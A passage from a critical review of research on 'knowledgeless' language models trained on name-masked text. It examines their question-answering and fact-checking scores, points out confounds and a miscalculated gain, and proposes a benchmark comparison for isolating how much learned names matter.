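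The first row shows that a no-document score can mislead about how much a model relies on memory when it has the passage. The ordinary model scored 40.3% without a passage and 46.8% with one. The knowledgeless model, which could recall almost nothing, scored 49.8% with the passage. A model of this size can therefore match the ordinary model's 46.8% with almost no recall, although the ordinary model may still have relied on memory.

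Knowledgeless models also did better than ordinary ones when search software supplied the passages, which didn't always contain the answer. Scores rose from 35.7 to 44.9 on Natural Questions, from 52.8 to 63.4 on TriviaQA, and from 79.6 to 84.2 on FEVER, a fact-checking test. The paper describes the relative gains as 20–25% on all three, but the gain on FEVER is 6%. The knowledgeless models also declined to answer more often. On Natural Questions, for example, they declined in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for the ordinary model.

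Cohen and colleagues attribute the gains to models relying less on memory and more on evidence. Their main comparison can't establish this, because the knowledgeless models also received questions and passages with the names replaced by markers, while the ordinary models received natural text. As noted earlier, markers can make an answer easier to find. Testing the ordinary models on the same marked text would help separate the effect of the training from that of the input.

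Other results in the paper also suggest that forgetting may not be the main cause. Replacing names in the training data with random names of the same type should also break the link between people and facts, but it raised the Natural Questions score only from 35.7 to 38.1. In another experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary model further on text with markers. Its average score with passages rose from 43.1 to 46.8, most of the way to the 48.1 of a fully knowledgeless model, though the extra training may account for part of that gain. Its average without passages fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, so it kept most of its memory.

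The researchers tested a knowledgeless model on natural text. Its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and its scores on four other tests changed by less than two points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. On HaluBench, a test of detecting made-up answers, the model scored 54.7 with markers, but no knowledgeless model scored below 61.2 in the main experiment.

For a benchmark builder, such pairs could solve the problem that famous people have clearer documents. Both models would read the same biographies in the same form, so

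effect of learned names = (famous − unknown, ordinary model) − (famous − unknown, knowledgeless model)

Clearer documents should help both models, so subtracting one gap from the other would remove most of that advantage. Cohen and colleagues don't report this comparison. The result would also apply only to the models tested, and theirs are far too small to represent current commercial ones. Their largest training run used 20 billion tokens, while large commercial models train on trillions. They leave open whether the pattern would hold at that scale.
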